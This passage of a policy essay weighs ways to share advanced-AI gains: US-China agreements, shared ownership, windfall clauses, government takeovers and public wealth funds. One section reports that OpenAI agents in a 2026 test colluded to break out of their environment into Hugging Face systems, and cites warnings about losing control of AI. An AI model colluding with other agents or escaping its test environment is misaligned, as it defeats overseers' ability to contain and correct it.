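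Forethought's more ambitious idea is a military that the two countries build together, controlled by AI and strong enough to stop either of them from breaking the agreement. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. An enforcer run by AI might be safer if both countries designed it and could check its motives. These checks would have to be very good, because a flaw known to only one side would give that side the decisive strategic advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. The enforcer would also have to stay ahead of both countries' own AI systems for as long as the agreement lasted.

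If the rivals developed the most advanced AI together, as Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025, neither would get it first, and they could avoid some of these problems. Forethought compares wider cooperation of this sort with the European Union, whose members gradually merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. One of their explicit aims was to become so dependent on each other that conflict would be harder to imagine.

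Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. The main risks it identifies include bureaucracy and poor decisions, and it accepts that centralising development could make power easier to abuse. It also says its own design is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations. That is a serious drawback here, because a project without China would leave the leading example of the commitment problem unsolved. Even if both countries joined, either could copy the shared system and improve it in secret, so they would still need to monitor each other.

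Governments could combine several of these methods. Forethought is unsure whether any combination would work but is more hopeful than not. It adds that leaders might reject the most promising options because they seem too strange. Leaders would also have to rely on methods that are almost untested, because an agreement made early enough to have favourable odds comes before anyone has much experience with them.

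### Owning a share from the start

The parties could also hand something over now instead of promising to pay later. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals compensating gains. A country ahead in AI could do the same by giving its rival computing power or access to its systems.

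Whoever receives a source of power can use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give up a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it could not trust him not to use them to demand more. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. A leading country might refuse to share its AI systems for the same reason.

Company shares are easier to give up. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world own their stock. In one version, a single American company sells shares to foreigners, including rival governments, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign owners to sell.

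A stake of this size could be worth a lot to a rival. Suppose that the United States and China each owned 20% of whatever the other stood to win, so that the winner kept 8,000 units and the loser received 2,000. With even odds of winning and logarithmic utility, each would value this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 4,000 units. The arrangement would provide most of the benefit of an even split, and the winner would need a 97.6% chance of success to justify risking its 8,000 units for the other 2,000.

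Bostrom expects ownership to last better than a new kind of promise, for two reasons. First, property rights are old and well tested, and many powerful people depend on them. Second, wealthy investors and politicians at home who own part of the company would have a personal reason to oppose seizing it.

This protection is weakest for a government's foreign rival, the owner who needs it most, because the government could seize only that rival's shares. Domestic investors would lose nothing directly and might even gain, so they would have less reason to object. The attempt might also require only a new law, in which case the 97.6% threshold would be easy to reach.

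Bostrom suggests making seizure harder by spreading the company's data centres across several countries. If the American government broke its promises, other governments could seize the equipment on their own territory as a last resort. Several parties might also share the means to disable important AI hardware remotely. These measures would work as long as the company needed that equipment, but a winner might be able to replace it. Bostrom and colleagues had already warned that owning a wide range of assets offers little protection if people violate contracts and property rights on a large scale. No one can buy shares in a secret military project, either. Bostrom says he does not have a very high level of conviction in the model, which he regards as close to how companies already develop AI.

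The model would spread the gains among the public more widely than an American government project, but still very unequally. Bostrom compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The girl in Azerbaijan probably can't afford shares in an AI company, so she would depend on a government or charity to buy some for her.

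Shares also differ in how much control they give. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipient of windfall clause payments an ownership stake, to make the clause harder to evade, but they want the stake to carry no votes, partly for legal reasons. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, though he would let some classes of share carry many more than others. A rival government with votes could object before the company acted against it, instead of waiting to find out whether it would be paid. The American government would probably find those votes much harder to accept than a claim on the profits.

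## The case that the signatories may not be those who end up in control

A promise to share the gains from advanced AI can be sincere and enforceable and still deliver nothing if someone who never made it ends up with the gains. A court can't order a company to share a windfall its rival earned. A treaty between two governments does little for either of them if a third party controls the most powerful AI. An agreement's signatories, the parties that have formally accepted it, therefore need to include whoever is in control when the gains arrive.

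### Rivals and buyers

The simplest failure is that a company that never signed ends up in control. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*, other leading American AI companies would do the same. The shares would go into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which began with the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

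The 5% stake OpenAI proposed was worth about $42.6 billion (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*), but it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. A source cited in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* said that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had not discussed government ownership with the administration. If only OpenAI gave up shares and Anthropic then won the race to build advanced AI, the American public's 5% stake would be in the losing company. The plan also left out Chinese developers, although Avcioglu reports that Washington was worried about Chinese models that were nearly as capable as some leading American ones and much cheaper.

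A signatory can also win but by then belong to a company that never signed. Elon Musk founded xAI as a separate company, but by July 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, owned it. Suppose xAI had signed a windfall clause while it was independent. O'Keefe and colleagues want the parent company to sign and the clause to count subsidiaries' profits, but xAI would have had no parent at the time. SpaceX could later use xAI's models throughout its business and earn the $5 trillion in the earlier example. If only $200 billion of this appeared in xAI's accounts, xAI would owe nothing, whereas a clause that covered SpaceX would bring in $488 billion.

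O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to treat deliberate profit-shifting as a breach of good faith. Deliberate shifting would be harder to prove against a new owner with ordinary business reasons for combining the two companies.

### When a government takes over

A government can take control without an AI company's agreement. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to let the American military use its AI without restrictions. Anthropic had refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened either to cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Pentagon officials planned to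 keep using Anthropic's tools whatever the company wanted.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and its reach is uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that it clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for products a company already sells. It may also let the president force a company to accept new contracts on his terms, but this power is largely untested. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case for removing the restrictions from Anthropic's contract than for making the company retrain its model. He adds that the threat may be enough without a court victory. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

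The government did apply the supply chain label, and Anthropic sued the Department of War and seventeen other federal departments and agencies. One of its claims was that the government was retaliating for its public statements on AI safety. If the courts uphold the label, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) expects the precedent to extend to every AI company that works in national security. It also points to new federal purchasing standards that require vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to use the AI it buys.

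This dispute was about how the military could use a product, and Anthropic kept its ownership and its other customers. It is therefore weak evidence that a government would seize a windfall, but better evidence that one would override a company's promises about who may use its AI and for what. In June of that year, the government also ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals, and the company suspended access to the models until officials lifted the restrictions. A company that had promised to share access with the whole world could not have obeyed that order without breaking its promise.

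Governments could go much further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several routes to an American national project, including nationalising the developers, building a separate government project and forming a partnership with companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the government might not need to own the companies. If its own project monopolised the computing power needed to train the best models, private developers could not compete. A company that had signed a windfall clause might still be willing to pay, but it would not earn the windfall profits it had promised to share.

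The recipient might still get something if the company were nationalised. In the United States, the company could claim compensation for the seizure, and the clause could treat that money as profit from a sale. The recipient would then get a share of what the company was worth when it was seized, but nothing from what the government earned afterwards. If the government bought out the shareholders instead, the money would go to them, and the company would have none of it to share. American citizens might still do well, since their government could spend the profits on them. People in other countries would be the most likely to lose, and a tax would also leave them out.

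O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signing will protect a company from nationalisation, but they concede that it could also make nationalisation more likely. Politicians might take the signature as a sign that the company expects enormous profits, and single it out. Some people already want governments to take over AI companies. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of such a dangerous technology, while the R Street Institute opposes state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

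### Control by a few people, or by nobody

Control can also change hands inside an organisation that looks the same from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argues that whoever controls an "army of superintelligences" could control the country. In an interview reported in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026), he says that even if developers keep control of such systems, a tiny group would hold more power than any group in history.

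This is a prediction, and no AI company has yet been used this way. But a contract does leave a gap here, because it gives the recipient a claim on the company and not on a few executives who direct its AI for their own purposes. The rest of the company might want to pay and be unable to. A treaty has the same gap if a faction takes over one of the governments that signed it.

Finally, the AI systems might escape everyone's control. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began exchanging messages during a test. OpenAI had given them an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual safety measures. At least 700 of them worked together to break out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of its systems without noticing at once,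 although this loss of control was temporary and a long way from AI systems taking over an economy.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of a much more serious version, in which people lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. A sharing agreement could reduce this risk by making developers less eager to cut corners, but once control was lost, there would be nobody to collect payment from.

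### Why weaker companies are likelier to sign

The windfall clause has a problem similar to adverse selection in insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy are those most likely to claim on it. The likelier a company is to make windfall profits, the more it should expect to pay, so the companies keenest to sign may be those that don't expect any. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company's willingness to sign "should be negatively correlated" with its chance of windfall profits in the near future.

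The effect could be large. Suppose seven companies are competing for the windfall in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, and one of them is certain to earn it 41 years from now. The leader has a 40% chance, two companies have 20% each and the other four have 5% each. The expected cost of signing is about $1.08 billion per percentage point, or about $43 billion for the leader, $22 billion for each of the next two and $5.4 billion for each of the others. If the goodwill from signing is worth $10 billion to every company, only the four weakest will sign. Those four are more than half of the industry, but there is only a 20% chance that one of them will win.

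The race model gives a similar result when firms know each other's capabilities. A leader then gains from the clause only because the race becomes safer, so it has less to gain if it was going to be safe anyway. From Bova and colleagues' formulas, the largest share it will pledge is

$$\frac{1-s}{w},$$

where $s$ is its safety level without a clause and $w$ is donation enmity, with a maximum of the whole prize. With a donation enmity of 0.2, a leader whose safety level would be 0.8 is willing to pledge everything. At 0.9 it will pledge at most half, at 0.95 a quarter, and at 1 nothing. In the main example the leader is already completely safe in 56% of races, so it would refuse to sign in more than half of them. These are also the races in which it is furthest ahead.

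Signing could also reveal weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues say that investors should, if anything, think less of a company's AI prospects after it signs. A company that needs to raise money therefore has a reason to wait even if it likes the terms. Bova and colleagues recognise that pledges would be signals when each firm knows only its own capability, but they leave this case for later research.

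Adverse selection matters less if likely winners also have the most to gain from signing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a government will seize its windfall. If it doesn't sign, it keeps 70% of the windfall on average. If it signs, the company would give up just under a tenth of whatever it kept, so signing leaves it better off if doing so lowers the chance of seizure to below about 22%. That threshold is the same whether the company has a 5% or a 40% chance of winning. Protection from governments could therefore attract strong companies in a way that a fixed amount of goodwill can't.

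OpenAI's proposal is some evidence for this, because one of the leading companies offered a share while it was under political pressure and preparing to sell stock to the public. Mint's *OpenAI mulls 5% US government stake to share AI wealth with Americans* quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw the offer mainly as a way to build goodwill with the administration. But the proposal was at a very early stage, and keeping to it would have become more expensive within months. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking by October, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion.

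### Contracts that wait for everyone

Companies may hesitate to sign for fear of being the only one to pay. An assurance contract removes this fear, because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed. In the version that the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed in 1989, people offer money towards something they would all use, and get it back if the total is too small. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed that if the contract failed, everyone who had signed should also get a bonus, so that signing would be worthwhile either way. Bova and colleagues build on this work by making their clause depend on every competitor joining.

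This protects the companies, but it can leave the public worse off. In the example with seven companies, unconditional promises from the four weakest give the public a 20% chance that the winner will owe it something. If those promises depend on all seven signing, the chance is zero.

Getting every signature is difficult even when most companies are willing. If each of the seven decided independently and was 90% likely to sign, all seven would sign only 48% of the time. Forethought also points out that any party to a deal among many can threaten to hold out for better terms. In the main race example, where both firms gain from pledging half the prize, whichever signed second could demand almost all of the other's gain in return for signing.

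Companies that don't exist yet cause a further problem. If the contract covers only a fixed list of competitors, a newcomer can race without having promised anything. If it requires all competitors to be members at all times, a newcomer that refuses to join releases everyone else from the contract.

Lowering the threshold to companies with a combined 80% chance of winning would help. The contract could then take effect even if all four of the weakest companies refused to sign, or if one of the two with a 20% chance did. A refusal by the leader, which has the most to lose by signing, would still block it. Tabarrok's bonus would not solve this, because the leader would get the bonus only if the contract failed, and its own signature could make the contract succeed.

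### What a 40% pledge is worth

These problems reduce the value of a pledge in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that some companies pledge 40% of any windfall to the public, that they have a 60% chance between them of winning, and that a winner among them would honour the promise half the time. The share of the windfall that the public can expect is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12,$$

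or 12%. The table shows how this changes with each part of the calculation.

| Situation | Chance that a signatory wins and keeps control | Chance that it pays | Share pledged | Expected share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Every possible winner signs | 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Better enforcement | 60% | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| A government takes over a quarter of winning signatories | 45% | 50% | 40% | 9% |
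| A larger pledge drives away a strong company | 30% | 50% | 60% | 9% |

In the last row, the companies promise 50% more, but the public can expect 25% less. A modest pledge that the leading company will sign can be worth more than a generous one from companies that are unlikely to end up in control.

Promises between rivals also lose value when an outsider might win, but they can still be worth making. Suppose the United States and China each have a 30% chance of gaining control of the 10,000 units in the earlier example. In the remaining 40% of cases, someone who has signed nothing gains control, and both countries get 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, each country values its position without a deal as much as a guaranteed 16 units. If the winner is sure to honour an agreement to split the total evenly, that agreement raises the figure to 166 units. This is about ten times the value of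 having no deal, but far below the 5,000 units each country would be guaranteed under the agreement if no one else could win.

### Making the promise follow the power

Buyers are the easiest problem to fix. The contract can forbid the company to sell its models or data centres to anyone who hasn't signed, and the company's charter can apply the same rule to a controlling stake. Publishing these terms would also stop a buyer from claiming not to know about them. Under such a rule, SpaceX would have had to accept xAI's imagined clause before buying xAI. But the rule would put off some buyers and lower the company's price, which gives a strong company another reason not to sign. The rule also wouldn't cover employees who left to found a competitor.

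Including governments as parties would deal with takeovers more directly. A government could promise to take on an AI company's pledge if it took over the company. It could also pass a law requiring every developer in the country to make the same pledge, which would remove domestic holdouts. Mint reports that a federal stake in AI companies would probably need an Act of Congress anyway.

Governments can change their minds, however. The Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's restrictions, according to Rozenshtein, before Hegseth directed in January 2026 that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". An analyst quoted by Business Standard expects other governments to demand similar stakes in return for access to their markets. If ten governments each took 5%, they would own half of the company, but private investors would probably resist long before that.

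Several governments could instead build the AI together, so that the signatories would control it from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if training runs come to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only big technology companies, national governments or an American-led allied project will be able to afford them. The allied project would not include China, but the paper argues that it would probably be safer and less open to misuse, partly because several governments would share the decisions.

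Another approach is to attach the obligation to something every developer needs. Buyers of advanced AI chips could be required to accept the sharing terms and to resell only to others who accept them. This would cover late entrants and rivals that had refused to sign. It would probably need legislation, because courts are often reluctant to let a seller's conditions follow goods to later owners. It would fail against a country that made its own chips, or a government that exempted its own project.

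The obligation could also attach to models, through the licence to use them. Anthropic's suspension of its models in June suggests that a developer will comply quickly when a government places a condition on particular systems. But models are easy to copy, and a developer could use an old model to train a new one and claim that the terms no longer applied. The licence would have to define which later models counted as descendants, and someone would need enough access to the developer's records to check.

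None of these terms would stop a faction that already controlled a company's AI. Stopping one would require limits on who can give the AI orders, and outsiders to check that insiders respect those limits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could help if the companies follow it. A sharing agreement could also require its members to adopt these controls and give the recipient a right to inspect them, well before there were any profits to divide.

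## The case for deciding later, or leaving it to governments

A promise that is harder to escape is also harder to correct if it was a mistake. Some people would therefore wait until they understand advanced AI better before setting anyone's share of the gains. Others think that elected governments should distribute those gains, whatever companies or rival powers agree among themselves.

### Regretting the outcome and regretting the reasoning

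Every insurance deal leaves somebody worse off in hindsight. The farmer whose bank stays dry hands over 37.5 sacks and may wish he had never agreed, but the deal was good when he made it. Forethought worries about a different kind of regret, in which someone becomes wiser and sees that their reasons for agreeing were bad from the start, whatever happened afterwards. A person might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many moral or personal uses for it. Societies stop children from marrying or taking on debt for similar reasons. These mistakes could be harder to repair than today's, because people may no longer be able to earn back lost wealth by working.

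Governments can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the Chinese government values each tenfold increase in resources equally, and accepts a guaranteed 1,000 units instead of an even chance of 10,000. The deal looks excellent at the time, because the government values the gamble at only 100 units. But if it later decides that every unit is equally valuable, it will see that it gave up a gamble worth about 5,000. An even split would have protected it, because a guaranteed 5,000 units is worth as much as that gamble even to a party that isn't risk-averse. The possibility of regret is therefore a stronger objection to lopsided deals than to even ones, at least between rivals with similar chances.

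Forethought cites the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers representing shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. By Forethought's account, a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

Vouchers were only one way insiders acquired state companies in that decade. The sellers also knew less than the buyers and needed cash more urgently, so their sales are weak evidence about what two governments with large staffs of analysts would do. They are better evidence about what could happen if ordinary people received claims on AI companies that they could sell while short of money.

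### Limiting what people can sign away

Forethought suggests several safeguards, including a test so that only people who understood a deal could enter it. Societies already disagree about how much understanding to require for organ donation and euthanasia, and would probably disagree here too. A strict test could also limit the benefits of insurance to the well educated.

Another safeguard is to cap how much anyone can stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Forethought has individuals in mind, but the United States and China could use the same limit. The winner would then keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. With even odds, this provides about 87% of the gain in expected utility from an even split if utility is logarithmic, and about 63% if it is square-root. For very risk-averse parties, a cap prevents the worst mistakes while keeping most of the insurance.

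Courts can also cancel a contract after it is signed because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not because of poor judgement alone. Forethought is open to broader grounds, as long as the judge considers only what the parties could have known when they signed. The parties could even agree to let a future AI model decide whether their deal had been badly conceived.

Whoever owed money under the deal would have a strong incentive to call it a mistake, so some sound deals would probably fail. Even so, if a judge wrongly cancelled one sound deal in ten at random, and the parties had logarithmic utility, each would value an even split as much as a guaranteed 3,380 units, compared with 100 units for no deal. But two great powers have no judge above them, and a winner could use such a clause as an excuse not to pay. A cap suits them better because nobody has to interpret it after the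 race.

The law already prevents many private deals of this kind. In most common law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Forethought favors relaxing such limits gradually, starting with the most promising and robust kinds of deal.

### What cannot wait

In reply to those who would rather wait, Forethought argues that some deals can only be made early. The surplus from a deal between rivals tends to shrink as one side pulls ahead, and a government that is certain to win has no selfish reason to share. If everyone waits to become wiser, the outcome of the race will determine the shares, and the winner may not care what the others have learned.

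This reply is much stronger for rivals than for the public. The public never had any possible winnings to trade, so its share doesn't depend in the same way on making a deal before anyone knows who will win. A government can tax a company after it has won, as long as the government can still collect. Someone who takes both sides seriously could therefore want rivals to guarantee each other a minimum now and leave the public's share to later legislatures. That would not help people in other countries, who have no legislature that can tax the winner.

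### A tax, a public fund and a private pledge

A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. It could hold shares in AI companies for the public and pay out part of their value each year. The table compares such a fund with a tax and a private pledge such as the windfall clause.

| | Who sets the terms | Why the company pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | A legislature, which can later change them | The law compels it | Mainly people in the taxing country |
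| Public fund | A legislature and the fund's managers | The fund already owns part of the company | Usually the country's citizens |
| Private pledge | The company and the recipient | A court can enforce the contract | Anyone the contract names |

Voters can remove a government that distributes the money badly, but not a company's directors. This is the main reason to prefer a tax or a public fund. O'Keefe and colleagues say they thoroughly support public solutions, though they count it as a possible strength of their clause that it needs no government action at first. An elected government's authority has limits too, since people in other countries can't vote for it.

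A tax also reaches companies that refuse to sign, because it covers every developer in the country. It might make the race safer too. In Bova and colleagues' model, firms take more precautions when the winner has to give up part of the prize, and a tax that firms expected to pay could have much the same effect. But it wouldn't cover foreign rivals, and a company strong enough to defy a court could probably refuse to pay it.

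Governments may need new taxes in any case. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who study taxation under transformative AI, begin with the standard advice for today's economies, which is to tax mainly wages and consumption. If AI takes over most jobs, revenue from wage taxes will shrink just as more people need support. Consumption taxes should last longer, but they would miss whatever AI systems use for purposes other than human consumption. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing wealth and data centers instead, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

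### What the recent proposals would commit anyone to

AI companies have mostly recommended public funds or shares for citizens. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included using sovereign wealth funds to give citizens a stake in AI revenues, but it warned that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. Its economic policy framework, released the following June, recommends investment accounts for all Americans, funded partly with shares in AI companies (Anthropic, 2026). The framework says the accounts should start before large job losses appear, because savings take time to grow. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that unprecedented unemployment would require new taxes and new ways to share the revenue, possibly including a basic income, but the company is less certain about the right answers in that case.

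These are non-binding recommendations to policymakers. The accounts also carry some of the risk of Russia's vouchers, because people could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. A worker who lost their job early might have to sell shares that would later have been worth far more. A fund that kept the shares and paid everyone a dividend would avoid this.

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The proposal leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI itself offers much less there: fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million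 in credits for using its models, and a series of discussions in Washington.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that companies above a certain valuation give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If they paid in newly issued shares and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

OpenAI's proposal to give the American government a 5% stake would involve much less money. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so the stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, every American would get about $9 a year.

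President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. CoinGape reports that he cited Intel as a model, and that the government bought about 9.9% of the chip maker's common stock for $8.9 billion in 2025 without getting a board seat. Because the public has already paid for the shares, it gains from a purchase like this only if they rise in value.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go furthest. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. It also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses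 if the companies' value fell. That is only partly true, because the public's half would lose value too, and the dividend would fall with it.

The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, says companies could not pay the tax from existing shares. A company would therefore have to issue as many new shares as it already had to give the public half. This would halve every current owner's percentage without bringing in any money. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality. Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Neither the bill nor Altman's yearly levy would need the companies' consent to take effect.

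As Fortune (2026) points out, the government could own shares in AI companies without those companies paying for the disruption they cause to workers. Policymakers would still have to agree on how to spend the income from the shares, and unless they chose to give more to people who had lost their jobs, a laid-off translator would get the same $1,000 as everyone else.

The companies might also get more from a small public stake than the public does. Tech Policy Press observes that giving up a little equity could cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A fund could still be worth having, but not if the government gave up useful safety rules in exchange for $9 a person.

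### Sharing the money without sharing control

A dividend gives people money but no say in what AI systems do. According to Quartz, Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", in which every citizen would get an allowance of AI use to spend, sell or donate. This would share access as well as money, but AI companies would still run the systems and decide which models people could use.

Voting shares partly answer this objection. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The people who proposed the tax that Sanders adopted wrote for the LPE Project, a group of legal scholars, that it would make the public "owners with a voice".

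But the commission could itself put too much power in a few hands, a concern the Washington Examiner raises in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Seven people would have half the votes in every large American AI company, and a president who gained influence over them could direct the whole industry.

Some public funds limit political interference. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, a board rather than elected officials chooses the managers and investment policy of Canada's public pension fund. Changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, also has a good reputation, but the country's parliament still argues about how the fund should use its rights as an owner. Protecting an AI fund as Canada protects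 its pension fund would make it harder for a president to capture. It would also weaken voters' control over the fund, and that control was the reason for giving the public votes.

Ownership can also weaken regulation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of a model. If a delay cut the company's value by a tenth, a government that owned 5% would lose $6.25 billion, and one that owned half would lose $62.5 billion. A larger stake would give the government more power to stop a dangerous model, but also a stronger financial reason not to. Citizens might also be reluctant to stop it, because their dividends would fall.

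A fund that owned half of every American developer would gain about equally whichever of them won, so it would have little reason to let any of them cut corners to finish first. It could vote for all of them to slow down together, while shareholders in only one company wouldn't want that company to slow down alone. But the fund would still profit if American companies beat Chinese ones, so its votes might do little to slow the race between the two countries.

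### People outside the bargain

An American tax or fund would leave out most of humanity. In O'Keefe and colleagues' main example, the company owes $488 billion a year. That is about $1,435 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, or about $49 each for ten billion people worldwide. The smaller payment could matter more to the person who gets it, because $49 is almost 7% of the yearly income of someone who lives on $2 a day, while $1,435 is only 2.4% of an income of $60,000. But American politicians answer to American voters, so they have little reason to share the money worldwide.

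Poorer countries could also lose what they have now. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI may close off the usual route out of poverty, industrialising by offering cheap labour. If people in rich countries lose their jobs first, they may also buy fewer goods from poor countries. A tax that the American government spent at home would do nothing about either loss.

Both AI companies acknowledge the problem in general terms. OpenAI's proposals focus mostly on the United States but say that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, and Anthropic says its principles are "intended to be global". Neither statement obliges anyone to send money abroad. Delivering the money would also be difficult, since Anthropic reports that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. A private pledge has an advantage here, because a company can promise money to people in any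 country without asking its own government to tax voters to fund it.

The same objection applies to a deal between the United States and China, which would divide most of the world's future resources between about a fifth of its people. Forethought replies that two centres of power are better than one, but that doesn't give anyone else a share. The two countries could, however, set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 units for the rest of the world, keep 4,000 each, and still get about 94% of the improvement that an even split between the two of them would bring, assuming logarithmic utility.

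But they may have no selfish reason to do it, because most countries can't offer a share of possible winnings in return. A few can offer something else. For example, a Dutch company makes the machines that chip makers need to produce the most advanced AI chips, so the Netherlands could ask for a share of the gains in return for continued supplies. It would lose that leverage once the winner could build such machines itself. Nigeria has nothing comparable to withhold, so it would depend on generosity, or on countries with more leverage insisting that any deal include it.

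## How fast the chance to agree disappears as leaders emerge

People disagree about whether rivals should agree early or wait, partly because they disagree about how long a deal will remain possible. If the United States and China could still reach a good deal in ten years, they could spend that time working out what they want from it. But if one of them is about to become the clear favourite, the other could lose nearly everything by waiting.

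### The surplus at different odds

In the example with 10,000 units, let $p$ be the American chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalents are $10^{4p}$ units for the United States and $10^{4(1-p)}$ for China, so the surplus is

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}.$$

The table shows how the chance to agree changes as the United States pulls ahead. The last column uses the square root to represent governments that mind risk less.

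| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept (logarithm) | Surplus (logarithm) | Surplus (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 (98% of the total) | 4,900 (49%) |
| 80% | 1,585 | 8,409 (84%) | 3,135 (31%) |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 (60%) | 1,763 (18%) |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,689 (37%) | 930 (9%) |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 (9%) | 193 (2%) |

With the logarithm, the surplus falls slowly at first and then quickly. It drops by 14% of the total as America's chance rises from 50% to 80%, and by more than half of the total between 90% and 99%. Both governments would accept an even split if America's chance was between about 8% and 92%. With the square root, that range shrinks to about 30% to 70%.

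Very risk-averse governments could therefore still agree on equal shares after one side had gained a substantial lead. But they would have little warning before the chance disappeared, because an intelligence explosion could take one side from 80% to 99% in less time than a treaty usually takes to negotiate.

### Why waiting is costly even when one side is ahead

Forethought shows that the surplus from an agreement should be expected to shrink over time, though a country that is already behind might prefer to wait and hope for more even odds. If both governments put the American chance at 80% today, that figure already includes everything they expect to happen. If they expected it to be 90% next year, they would already say 90%. News can still move the estimate either way, but the possible changes, weighted by their probability, must average to zero.

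If next year's news is equally likely to move the American chance from 80% to 70% or to 90%, the surplus would rise by 944 units in the first case and fall by 2,392 in the second. On average it would drop from 8,409 to 7,685. The average falls from any starting point, because a step towards certainty always lowers the surplus by more than an equal step in the other direction raises it.

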